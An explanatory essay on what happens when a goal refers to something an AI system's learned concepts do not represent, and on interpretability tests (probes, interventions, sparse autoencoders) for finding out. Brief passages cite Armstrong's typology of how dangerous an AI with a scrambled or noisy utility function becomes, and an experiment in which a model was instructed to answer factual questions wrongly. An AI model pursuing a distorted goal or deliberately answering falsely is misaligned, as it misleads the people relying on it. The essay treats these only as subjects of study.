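# When a Goal Lies Outside an AI System's Learned Concepts

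## What it means for a goal to lie outside a system's concepts

An AI system that acts on the world, or judges parts of it, works from some description of the world. A chess program's description consists of pieces on squares, and a thermostat's consists of a single temperature. Training produces a neural network's description, in the form of many internal quantities that respond to different things in the input. The people who use a system state their goals in terms of their own description, which may not match the system's. A goal can therefore be clear to the person who sets it but concern something for which the system has no concept, or only a blurred or very roundabout one.

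Writers on AI safety first met this problem in agents that revise their model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains that an agent's goal may refer to states or objects in its model of the environment. If the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, and the agent must settle on one before it can plan. The usual example is a machine built to make as much diamond as possible, whose definition of diamond depends on a theory of physics that it later discards. A system can also receive a goal that never fitted its concepts, even if its concepts never change. Someone then has to judge what kind of misfit it is, how much the system can still achieve, and whether a faster computer would help.

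A *goal* here is a ranking or scoring of outcomes that someone can state without using the system's own concepts. Its *referent* is the thing or property in the world that the goal is about. If a hospital wants more patients to recover, the referent is recovery, not the database entry "recovered", even though a scheduling program may only ever receive the entry. The system's *ontology* is the set of distinctions and concepts it uses to model the world. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. The meaning here is the one used in computer science, which Pärnpuu (2016) describes in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* as the way a particular system represents reality.

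A *feature* is a quantity that a system computes about its input and can use in further computation, such as the brightness of an image patch or an estimate of how far away an object is. Two situations x and y are in the same *cell* if every feature has the same value in both, that is, if fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(y) for every feature fᵢ that the system has. Any further computation takes the features as its input, so it can merge cells but cannot split them. However long the system computes, it produces the same output for x and y, or the same probabilities for each output if it chooses at random.

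### Three kinds of mismatch

The system may have nothing that represents the referent, which is then called a *missing referent*. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so a person without a detector who must pick the safe room out of several can only guess, however carefully they study the walls and furniture. In the pure form of this case, every cell contains the same proportion of good and bad situations, so choosing one cell over another doesn't help. In real cases the proportions often differ. If rooms with old boilers contain the gas more often, then "old boiler" is a *proxy*, something the system does represent that correlates with the referent in some conditions. The person still can't perceive the gas, but can do better than chance by avoiding rooms with old boilers.

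The system may instead have concepts in the right area that divide it too coarsely. *Grain* is how finely a system's cells divide the situations that matter to a goal. A clerk who files letters by town has a useful concept of where letters go, but this filing can't get each letter to the right street, because one pigeonhole holds letters for a hundred streets. The goal requires distinctions within a single cell. Some of the clerk's pigeonholes may still be adequate, such as the one for a village with a single street, and this partial success distinguishes *wrong grain* from a missing referent in its pure form.

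Cells can also be too fine. A clerk with a separate pigeonhole for every house has kept every distinction needed to sort by street, but must now know which houses make up each street. This is an example of the remaining kind of mismatch, in which the system can express the goal only as a long *composition*, a rule that builds a concept by combining features it already has. Someone who can divide but has never heard of leap years can still identify them by checking that the year is divisible by 4 and, if it is divisible by 100, also by 400. This requires no further information, only more steps than looking at a calendar, and other compositions are much longer.

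### Limits and costs

Whether a mismatch stops a system or only slows it down depends on what stays fixed among the system's concepts (its cells), the information it receives about the situation at hand, and its computing budget. After specifying these, one can compare three scores.

- The *full score* is the best that any chooser could reach who knew everything relevant about the options.
- The *cell score* is the best that any rule could reach whose only input is the values of the system's features, however long the rule.
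- The *budget score* is the best that the system can reach with rules it can actually find and run on the budget it has.

None of these can exceed the one before it. A *limit* is the gap between the full score and the cell score: a shortfall that no amount of computation removes while the concepts and the information stay as they are. A *cost* is the extra computation, memory, data or instruction that the system needs in order to reach a score no higher than its cell score. "Extra" means more than an otherwise similar system would need if it had the referent as a ready-made feature. The whole shortfall is then a sum:

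full score − budget score = (full score − cell score) + (cell score − budget score)

Suppose the three scores are 100, 80 and 65. Of the 35 missing points, 20 are lost to a limit and 15 to a shortage of computation. A larger computer may recover some or all of the 15, but none of the 20. As long as the available computation stays fixed, however, the shortage has the same effect as a limit. Similarly, someone who knows the leap-year rule but divides slowly will make mistakes that look like ignorance of the rule if they have only one second to classify each year.

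Information, which is held fixed, is different from data, which count among the resources needed for learning. Information here means what the system can register about the particular case, such as what the robot can register about the box in front of it now. Data are past examples from which the system learns how to use that information. A million labelled examples can teach someone the leap-year rule, but the clerk cannot learn from them which street a letter is for if the clerk sees only the name of the town.

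What to hold fixed is also open to dispute in real systems, because a system may receive more information than its features retain. For example, a camera may register a small mark on an object while every later stage of processing discards it. With its features fixed, the system cannot pursue a goal that depends on the mark, but it could if it were allowed to learn a new feature from the camera's signal. A claim that a system "cannot" pursue a goal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the features are held fixed.

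### The boxes

A small example makes each kind of mismatch measurable. A robot picks one box from a large, well-mixed stock of closed boxes. Each of four possible marks is either present or absent on a box, which gives 2⁴ = 16 kinds of box, all equally common. Some boxes also have a hidden property u, which can be pictured as a coin sealed inside. Half the boxes of each kind have u, so it is independent of the marks. The robot may inspect as many boxes as it likes before it picks, so it never fails merely because the right kind did not turn up. Its score is its success rate, the share of picks that satisfy the goal over many repetitions.

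Three goals, each with its own robot, stand for the three kinds of mismatch.

| Goal | What the robot distinguishes | Number of cells | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: u holds | all four marks, and nothing else | 16 | missing referent |
| B: marks 1, 2 and 3 are all present | marks 1 and 2 only | 4 | wrong grain |
| C: an odd number of marks is present | all four marks | 16 | long composition |

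Each case considers the best rule that could be built from the robot's own features, so poor training cannot explain a poor score. In practice, a poor score may come from poor training as easily as from poor concepts. Unlike real networks, the example also has only a few features, which take only two values, do not depend on one another, and can be read off a list.

### Bits of optimization

A success rate alone does not show how much a robot contributes. Picking a good box nine times in ten is no feat if nine boxes in ten are good. The natural comparison is with blind choice, and the best-known way of making it comes from an early theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the size of the outcome space, which for a finite space can be a plain count. Take the outcome that some process reached.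 Count the outcomes that rank at least as high, compare that number with the total, and take a logarithm:

optimization power of x = log₂ (number of all outcomes ÷ number ranked at least as high as x)

The result is measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later discussion of the proposal, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. This amounts to 2 bits, since two outcomes in eight, or one in four, are at least that good. Hitting a one-in-a-million target amounts to about 20 bits. The post replaces the count of outcomes with a default probability, which is the chance of doing as well if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. It also extends the measure from a single outcome to an action by averaging over the outcomes the action may bring about.

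For yes-or-no goals such as those of the boxes a simpler measure will do. Let s be the robot's success rate and r the rate that random choice would give. Then

bits of optimization = log₂ (s ÷ r)

Each bit doubles the success rate. This measure differs from Yudkowsky's whenever success is uncertain. For example, one box in sixteen satisfies the practice goal "all four marks are present". On Yudkowsky's measure, a success scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits and a failure scores 0, because every outcome ranks at least as high as a failure. A robot with success rate s therefore averages 4s bits.

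| Success rate s, with r = 1/16 | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | log₂ (s ÷ r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/16 (chance) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/32 (worse than chance) | 0.125 | −1 |

The two measures agree when success is certain. When it is not, a robot that does no better than chance scores zero on the simpler measure but a quarter of a bit on the averaged one, because of its lucky hits. Scoring chance at zero is what matters most when asking whether a system's concepts help it reach a goal at all. But the simpler measure needs a success rate, so it cannot grade a single outcome as Yudkowsky's measure can. It also ignores how outcomes rank, so a box that misses the practice goal by one mark counts no better than a box with no marks.

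Both measures depend on the baseline. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that fixing the default distribution is the entire problem, since nobody can say how much optimization went into getting a taco without already knowing that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. In the boxes example, the baseline is by stipulation a blind pick from the stock. For a deployed system, somebody has to choose the baseline, and a careless choice can change the result by several bits. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate exact values for most real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to reason with.

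Neither formula includes effort. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the proposal ignores the number of trials. Another compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many, where the end points may be equally improbable but the second search is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied that effort is a different thing to measure. Leaving it out is useful here because it separates what a system's concepts permit from the effort the system needs to get there. Bits computed from the cell score measure the first, and a separate count of steps, memory and examples measures the second. Yudkowsky's remarks on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, suggest that this count should distinguish one-time work from repeated work, since the programmers did their work once while the machine has to search afresh in every game. A long composition likewise takes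 work once to find the rule and again to run it at each choice.

### Two earlier classifications

Others have classified these difficulties before, mostly with the ontological crisis in mind. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, drew up an informal typology of five cases, which Pärnpuu reprints. In the first, the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, which Armstrong thought very unlikely and not dangerous. In the second and third, the AI's utility function, the numerical form of its goal, is completely scrambled. Armstrong rated the danger low if the AI cannot influence the function's value and very high if it can, though in that case people may notice the change. In the last two, noise is added to the function. He rated the danger maximal if there is a lot of noise, because the change is hard to detect, and high if there is a little, with a small chance that some precautions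 still work.

Armstrong's typology sorts cases by their consequences. Danger does not rise steadily with damage to the goal, since an agent that has lost its goal entirely is fairly harmless, while an agent with a recognizable but distorted goal is the most dangerous. Of the three kinds of mismatch, a missing referent in its pure form has the same effect as the row in which the AI cannot influence its utility, because if value varies only within cells, none of the AI's choices can change it. The two rows with noise resemble wrong grain because the system's ranking partly agrees with the original goal, though the noise may come from a bad translation rather than from coarse cells. Long composition has no row because the typology describes what happens to a goal, and it leaves out goals that survive intact but take a very long combination of concepts to express.

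Pärnpuu's thesis argues that the "ontology identification problem", the problem of keeping a goal's effect the same while the system's ontology changes, is an umbrella term for several problems that differ in difficulty and call for different tools. The thesis sorts these problems by cause. One large group concerns granularity, the extent to which a description breaks a thing into distinguishable smaller parts. For example, water can be described by its molecules or by its hydrogen and oxygen atoms. Another group concerns context, and two special cases belong to neither group.

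| Pärnpuu's category | Example | Nearest kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: simple reduction | heat restated in molecular terms | long composition, often quite short |
| Granularity: multiple realizability | pain, which many different physical states produce | long composition |
| Granularity: incommensurability | mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | depends on the goal |
| Environmental context | text without its punctuation | wrong grain, in this example |
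| Social context | who counts as a person | none: the goal itself shifts |
| Warrantless goals | finding a sister who does not exist | none: the world lacks the referent |
| Perverse instantiation | paralysing faces into smiles to "make us smile" | none: the stated goal differs from the intended one |

Most of what Pärnpuu calls granularity concerns a move to finer detail, which loses no information. The system then has to compose the old concept from the finer ones. In simple reduction, it can do this with a "bridge law", a rule that equates a term of the old theory with terms of the new. Under multiple realizability, no single equation is enough, and the system has to group many fine-grained states under one concept, perhaps without knowing all of them. In Pärnpuu's example, an agent that knows one genetic route to blue eyes, and is unaware that other genes matter, would not notice that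 it faces this problem. Solving it takes more data, potentially a lot more.

The clearest example of cells that are too coarse appears under environmental context. A program that receives only letters cannot tell "You know what this is" from "You know what this is?" or from two other readings that Pärnpuu lists, so all four fall in one cell. Pärnpuu admits in a footnote that the case is partly one of granularity, and more generally that the categories overlap and most real cases involve several at once.

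Incommensurability, which Pärnpuu ranks as the hardest of all, is also the hardest to classify. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, Pärnpuu holds that two general theories may account for the same observations with concepts that have no logical relation to one another, so no bridge law connects the old goal to the new vocabulary. It is doubtful that this is a missing referent, though it looks like one. If both theories fit the same observations, a system that changes theories can still tell the same observable cases apart, so it can still express a goal about those cases, however hard the expression is to find. The serious problem arises only for a goal about the abandoned concept itself. This is closer to the case of the non-existent sister, because nothing in the world corresponds to the concept and better concepts would not help.

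So the thesis covers long composition thoroughly and wrong grain briefly, but contains almost nothing about referents that exist but that the system never represented. This is because an ontological crisis begins with an agent whose programmers wrote its goal in the agent's own concepts, so the agent already had a concept for the referent. A robot that has only ever read marks never had a concept of the coin its owner wants.

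## Finding out which concepts a system has

The robot's features come from a short list, so anyone can check whether the list includes the coin. A trained neural network has no such list. For each input, it computes thousands of numbers, called *activations*, and nobody chose what any of them should stand for, so finding out whether the network represents a goal's referent requires experiments. A sensible order is to collect examples of the outcomes the goal is about, check whether the activations distinguish them, alter the activations to see whether behaviour changes, and then watch the system in situations where the referent and its proxies do not occur together.

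### Collecting examples of outcomes

The labels on the examples have to come from outside the system. A hospital that wants patients to recover must have doctors examine a sample of patients, because labels copied from the database entry "recovered" would only test whether the network represents the entry. For goal A, someone has to open boxes and look for the coin.

The examples also have to remove accidental correlations. Suppose 90% of the boxes with mark 1 in one warehouse contain a coin, but only 10% of the boxes without the mark do. On a typical sample from this warehouse, a test that detects only mark 1 will appear to detect coins with 90% accuracy. The tester needs to add boxes with the mark but no coin, and boxes with a coin but no mark, until the mark no longer predicts whether a box contains a coin.

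Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, took this precaution with speech. They tested whether four language models that accept audio represent *prosody*, the pitch, timing and intensity of an utterance. The words of a sentence often reveal its tone, so they chose recordings that only prosody distinguishes, in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement, or in different moods.

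### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The tester runs the network on the labelled examples, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them, while the network itself stays unchanged. The tester then scores the probe on examples kept out of its training. Most probes are linear, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives their form as

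ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations, training sets the weights W and the offset b, and g turns the weighted sum into a label or a probability. The method dates back to Alain and Bengio, who in 2017 used linear classifiers to study the intermediate layers of networks, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the referent, unless the probe has memorized which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, called a control task, which assigns random labels to words. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, we can infer little about the network from its accuracy on the real ones.

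Even when a linear probe really recovers a quantity, its success may have little to do with what the network learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated inputs from two hidden numbers and passed them through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. This is possible because a weighted sum of enough arbitrary features can approximate nearly any smooth function of the inputs.

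They therefore also ran the prediction in reverse, from the two hidden numbers to the activations, and measured how much of the variation in the activations the numbers explain. At a width of 1,024 units, the share was about 20% in the random network, 78% in a network trained without a penalty on large weights, and 99% in one trained with the penalty. The ordinary probe scored perfectly in all three cases. Six pretrained vision models scored between the extremes. The reverse test also assumes a linear arrangement, so a network that encodes a quantity faithfully along a curve will score low too.

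If a probe separates good outcomes from bad ones on fresh examples, the system's cells separate them to at least that extent, so the referent is not missing in the pure sense. This result alone doesn't show whether training gave the system a ready-made feature for the referent or only the materials for one. Comparing it with the result from an untrained network of the same design, as Peng and Nuchged did, helps to answer that question.

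A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The simplest reason is that a linear probe can only find what a weighted sum can express. The features of goal C's robot fully determine whether a box has an odd number of marks, but half of the boxes with any given mark have an odd number, and so do half of those without it. A logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, therefore ends its training on all sixteen kinds of box with every weight at zero and does no better than chance. Linear probes also fall short in practice, though to a lesser degree. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, across several languages.

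The test may also have too little data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who uses a linear probe to look for gender information in a language model. She scores the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text of one class above a random text of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scores 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The same probe on the same model scores 0.70 on a realistic collection in which 70% of the sentences mention no gender, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions of gender.

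Much of this drop is arithmetic. Let α be the share of texts that contain a gender marker, and suppose that the model separates marked texts perfectly and places neutral texts in the middle. The probe then ranks every pair correctly except those in which both texts are neutral, where it can only guess. The formula that Hai and Li derive for the best possible AUC reduces in this case to

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² ÷ 2

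With α = 0.3, even a perfect representation yields no more than about 0.76. With fifty texts of each class, sampling error typically moves a useless probe's AUC about 0.06 away from 0.5, so an AUC of 0.55 could easily be luck. Hai and Li found the predicted curves in six open-weight models, and recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". To detect a share of marked texts half as large, an audit needs about four times as many texts.

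### Information that a reader cannot use

A message can contain information that its reader cannot extract. For example, someone with unlimited computing power who intercepts an enemy's encrypted message can decrypt it and learn the enemy's plans, so standard information theory counts the message as highly informative about those plans. But the message is no more useful than noise to a reader who cannot break the cipher.

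Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the measure of information depend on the reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, let Y be what the reader wants to predict, and let X be the evidence. First take the rule in V that predicts Y best without X, and record its average error, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. Call this error H_V(Y | ∅). Do the same for the best rule with access to X, which gives H_V(Y | X). The usable information is the reduction in error:

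I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. No computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y, by the data processing inequality, just as computation can merge cells but not split them. But computation can increase usable information when V is restricted. As Xu and colleagues point out, decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it raises the usable information from almost none to a great deal for anyone who can read plain text.

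The boxes allow an exact comparison. The amounts below are in bits of uncertainty about whether a box satisfies the goal, not bits of optimization. The last two columns show how much information a reader can get from the features of each goal's robot, first using any possible rule and then using a logistic probe.

| Goal | Uncertainty without the features | Information for an unlimited reader | Usable by a logistic probe |
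|---|---|---|---|
| A: the coin | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B: marks 1, 2 and 3, seen through marks 1 and 2 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| C: an odd number of marks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The probe gives the same result for A, which has no information about the concept, as for C, which has all of it. Anyone who relied on the probe alone would conclude that C lacks the information, when it is only hard to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation may hold a lot of information about a label, but little that is usable, if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

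More powerful probes reduce this risk but are more likely to compute the concept themselves instead of reading it from the system. The best choice of V depends on what the tester wants to know. To estimate the cell score, the tester should allow any rule the data can support. To learn what the system's own later stages can detect, the tester should choose a V that resembles those stages. Peng and Nuchged used linear predictors because the last step of a language model, which turns activations into scores for words, is linear.

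### Interventions

A network can carry information that plays no part in its decisions, such as leftovers from earlier processing. An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The tester picks a direction in the space of activations, such as the one given by a probe's weights, and changes the activations along it while the network is running. The later layers then work from the changed activations. The change may remove the component along that direction (*ablation*), add to it, or replace it with the value from another input. The tester compares the output with that of an ordinary run and with runs that contain a random change of similar size. In an early example, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the direction that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance fell.

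Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the idea to a probe for truth. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They split its activations into 16,384 candidate features and ranked these twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

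The features on both lists were chosen partly for their effect on the answer, so they were bound to affect it more. The stronger evidence is that removing the probe-only features had little effect on the answer, although it shifted the probe's own output far more. The gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, in a stricter test where the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. The changed answers also did not make the model more truthful. Of the 90 answers that changed in one set of 800, 86 went from "true" to "false", so the edit mostly pushed the model towards one answer.

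*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split for toxicity and truthfulness in two small models. Removing the parts of the computation that fed only the probe flipped no outputs in three of the four combinations of model and concept, and 25% of outputs in the fourth. Removing the parts that fed only the output flipped every output in all four combinations.

If behaviour changes as predicted, and much more than under random edits, the system uses something along that direction for the task. The tester should still check that the edit doesn't just favour one answer whatever the input. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may not use the information, but it may also have a second copy elsewhere or use the information only in other tasks.

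### Cases that separate the referent from its proxies

The last test needs no access to activations. In the warehouse where mark 1 and the coin usually go together, a robot that always picks a box with mark 1 succeeds nine times in ten. To test a robot, the tester offers it pairs of boxes, one with the mark but no coin and the other with a coin but no mark. A robot that follows the mark will choose wrongly every time, one that can detect the coin and seeks it will choose correctly, and one that responds to neither will be right about half the time.

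Correct choices rule out only the proxies that the pairs were designed to separate. A real robot that chooses correctly could still be responding to the weight of the box. Wrong choices show that the robot does not pursue the referent here, but they don't show whether it lacks the concept, has it and ignores it, or pursues something else. Behaviour over a wide range of goals can reveal more, and under some conditions it is enough to recover part of an agent's model of the world.

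Separating cases can locate the fault when combined with probes. Peng and Nuchged distinguish three kinds of model that may all label a question as a statement: one that never takes in the prosody, one that misclassifies it internally, and one that represents it correctly but doesn't use it. In three of their four models, probes found both intonation and emotion in the signal that reaches the language model. The fourth, Phi-4, kept the difference between questions and statements but lost most of the emotion, which is the closest the study comes to a missing referent. On one set of recordings with matched words, probes on Phi-4's audio stage reached at most 52% accuracy, less than on an untrained copy, while probes on the other models reached about 72%.

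In the other cases, the main problem was that the models represented the tone but made too little use of it in their answers. The researchers compared each model's answers to the audio with its answers to a bare transcript and to a transcript with a written note of the tone. In eight of eleven combinations of model and recordings, the correct category could be read from activations late in the network. Yet in seven of the eleven, the audio improved the answers less than the written note did. Editing the activations moved the answers in the predicted direction, but the edit again favoured one category rather than correcting each answer. A better audio stage might help Phi-4 with emotion, but it would do little for a model that already represents the tone and doesn't use it in its answers.

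### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of basic features

A probe can only look for a concept that the tester has already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* works without labels and splits activations into a large number of candidate features, which people interpret afterwards. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define it by two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f(x), and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

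f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ sets negative values to zero or applies a similar cut-off. Training minimizes the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for using many entries at once:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

S measures how many entries of f(x) are active, or how strongly, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each entry is a *latent*, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. The experimenter chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size.

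If one latent responds to the referent across varied examples, the activations contain the concept in a simple form, though only an intervention can show that the network uses it. Failing to find such a latent is weak evidence that the concept is absent, because a dictionary of another size might have contained one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating the learned dictionary as "the" unique set of features.

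Whether a concept is simple or compound depends on the vocabulary one starts from, as an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before it and blue. He used it to ask why green emeralds should lead anyone to expect more green ones rather than more grue ones. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. To an English speaker, "grue" combines a colour and a date. But to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would seem just as compound, because it covers things that are either examined before the date and grue, or not examined before it and bleen.

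The same thing happens with the boxes. If we replace the feature "mark 4 is present" with a feature P, "an odd number of marks is present", and keep marks 1, 2 and 3, the new list produces the same sixteen cells as the old one. Goal C is now a single feature, but mark 4 needs a long composition, because it is present exactly when an odd number of the features mark 1, mark 2, mark 3 and P hold. A list with one feature for each of the sixteen kinds would make goal C a sum of eight features. These changes leave every goal's cell score the same and affect only which goals are complicated to express.

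Leask and colleagues found this sort of dependence in language models. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two from Gemma 2 2B. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, counting a latent as new if the reconstruction improved and as a duplicate of something the smaller dictionary already covered if it got worse. Since testing every combination would take too long, they sorted latents by the similarity of their directions. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 of the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Reconstruction error fell with each increase in dictionary size, from 2.72 to 1.14, with no sign of a natural stopping point.

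Larger dictionaries also contain latents that combine several concepts. A small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so describing a blue square takes two of them. A larger one has room for nine latents, one for each combination, so describing the square takes only one, which lowers the penalty. To find such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder of 2,304 latents on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and both language models studied are small.

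The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two further ways a dictionary can misrepresent concepts. In *absorption*, a concept's latent doesn't activate on some of the concept's instances. For example, a "dog" latent might not activate on poodles because a "poodle" latent already covers them. In *hedging*, a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features into one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to the training objective, which favours features that can be off without restricting what the others do. Dog and poodle fail this condition because every poodle is a dog, so the poodle feature must be off whenever the dog feature is.

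Training may not reach the solutions that such theories describe. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. None recovered the full set, and none merged features in the predicted way. All reconstructed the data almost perfectly, though their latents typically lay far from any true feature. The runs covered only ten of 165 planned settings, but they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

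An autoencoder alone cannot determine whether a goal has its own feature or must be composed from other features. But the choice of vocabulary is not arbitrary in a working system, because the later layers have to use the information in a particular form. For judging a goal, a concept counts as basic if the system's own readout can use it directly, and interventions are the best available test of that.

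### Concepts that language models can put into words

Recent work on larger models suggests that having a concept also depends on which tasks can use it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to express in words. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, they estimated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives one direction per token at each layer, and these directions can be used to rank words for any set of activations.

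Researchers can also use the same directions to intervene on a model. When a model read a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A single swap that replaced France with China also changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Swaps of this kind succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength.

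These verbalizable components make up a small part of what the models represent, never more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The models also use much of the rest. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Hugo. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all three tasks, but continuing the passage did not depend on it.

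In another experiment, the models continued text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. They broke the lines in roughly the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number components made no difference. When the models were asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and a swap changed the reply from 46 to 65. These two experiments used only eight and eleven passages. The lens also covers only concepts that have their own single token, and it may misread small numbers, for which swaps often failed. Still, a tester who looked only at the lens while the model was wrapping lines would have wrongly concluded that the model had no representation of line length.

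## Judging a goal whose referent is not represented at all

If flexible probes trained on plenty of labelled examples cannot predict the referent from the activations, and the system does no better than chance on cases that separate the referent from its proxies, the tester has good evidence that the referent is not represented. The remedy depends on where the information was lost. Further training on the same input can recover information that earlier training discarded, but if the input never carried it, the system needs a new source of information, such as a detector.

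### Nothing in the input, or nothing left of it

Networks discard much of the information in their input. A network that learns to read handwritten addresses, for example, can drop the colour of the ink and read just as well. A tester can check whether a referent was discarded in this way by training a new classifier on the raw input, with the same labels but none of the system's features. If the classifier succeeds, the information is in the input, but if it fails, the same doubts arise as with a failed probe.

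The speech model Phi-4 lost most of the information about emotion in its recordings. It seems to have discarded this information during training, because on one set of recordings an untrained copy of its audio stage kept more of it than the trained one did.

The robot with goal A has the other problem, because nothing it receives depends on the coin. Let pₖ be the share of boxes in cell k that contain a coin, and let qₖ be the probability that the robot picks from cell k. Its success rate is

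s = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₁₆p₁₆

Every pₖ is 1/2 and the qₖ add up to 1, so s = 1/2 whatever the robot does. Random choice also succeeds half the time, so the robot achieves log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/2) = 0 bits of optimization. A chooser that could see the coins would achieve log₂ (1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. A faster processor or a longer search can change only the qₖ, so neither can raise s. Labelled examples don't help either, because opening a million boxes would give the robot a very precise estimate of the fraction of each kind that contains a coin, but no way to tell which boxes those are.

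The general reason is the data processing inequality: computation cannot add information. The referent u affects the input x, the system computes its features f from x, and it bases its choice on f. So

I(u; choice) ≤ I(u; f) ≤ I(u; x)

where I is Shannon's mutual information. If I(u; x) is zero, the input is to blame. If I(u; x) is positive but I(u; f) is zero, the system's own processing has lost the information. A clever enough robot might think of shaking the boxes, but any gain would then come from the rattle, which is a new input.

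Now suppose that sealing a coin inside sometimes leaves a faint bulge in the lid, which the robot's camera records but its features don't represent. With those features the robot still scores 1/2. After further training on the camera's signal it could score 1, even if only one coin in ten causes a bulge, provided that nothing else does. The robot can inspect as many boxes as it likes until it finds a bulge. In the formula above, s can never exceed the largest pₖ, and it reaches that value when the robot always picks from the corresponding cell. One reliable cell is therefore enough if the robot only has to pick boxes, but not if it has to sort every box.

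### What broad competence requires

Goal A is a single goal whose referent leaves no trace. A system that achieves many different goals in the same environment must know more about that environment than a system that pursues only Goal A. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect, which gives a minimum for what a competent agent must have learned.

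The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P, called a transition probability. These probabilities do not change over time, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always sees the full state. Its policy is a fixed rule that chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal.

The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these sub-goals, and an agent can meet a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

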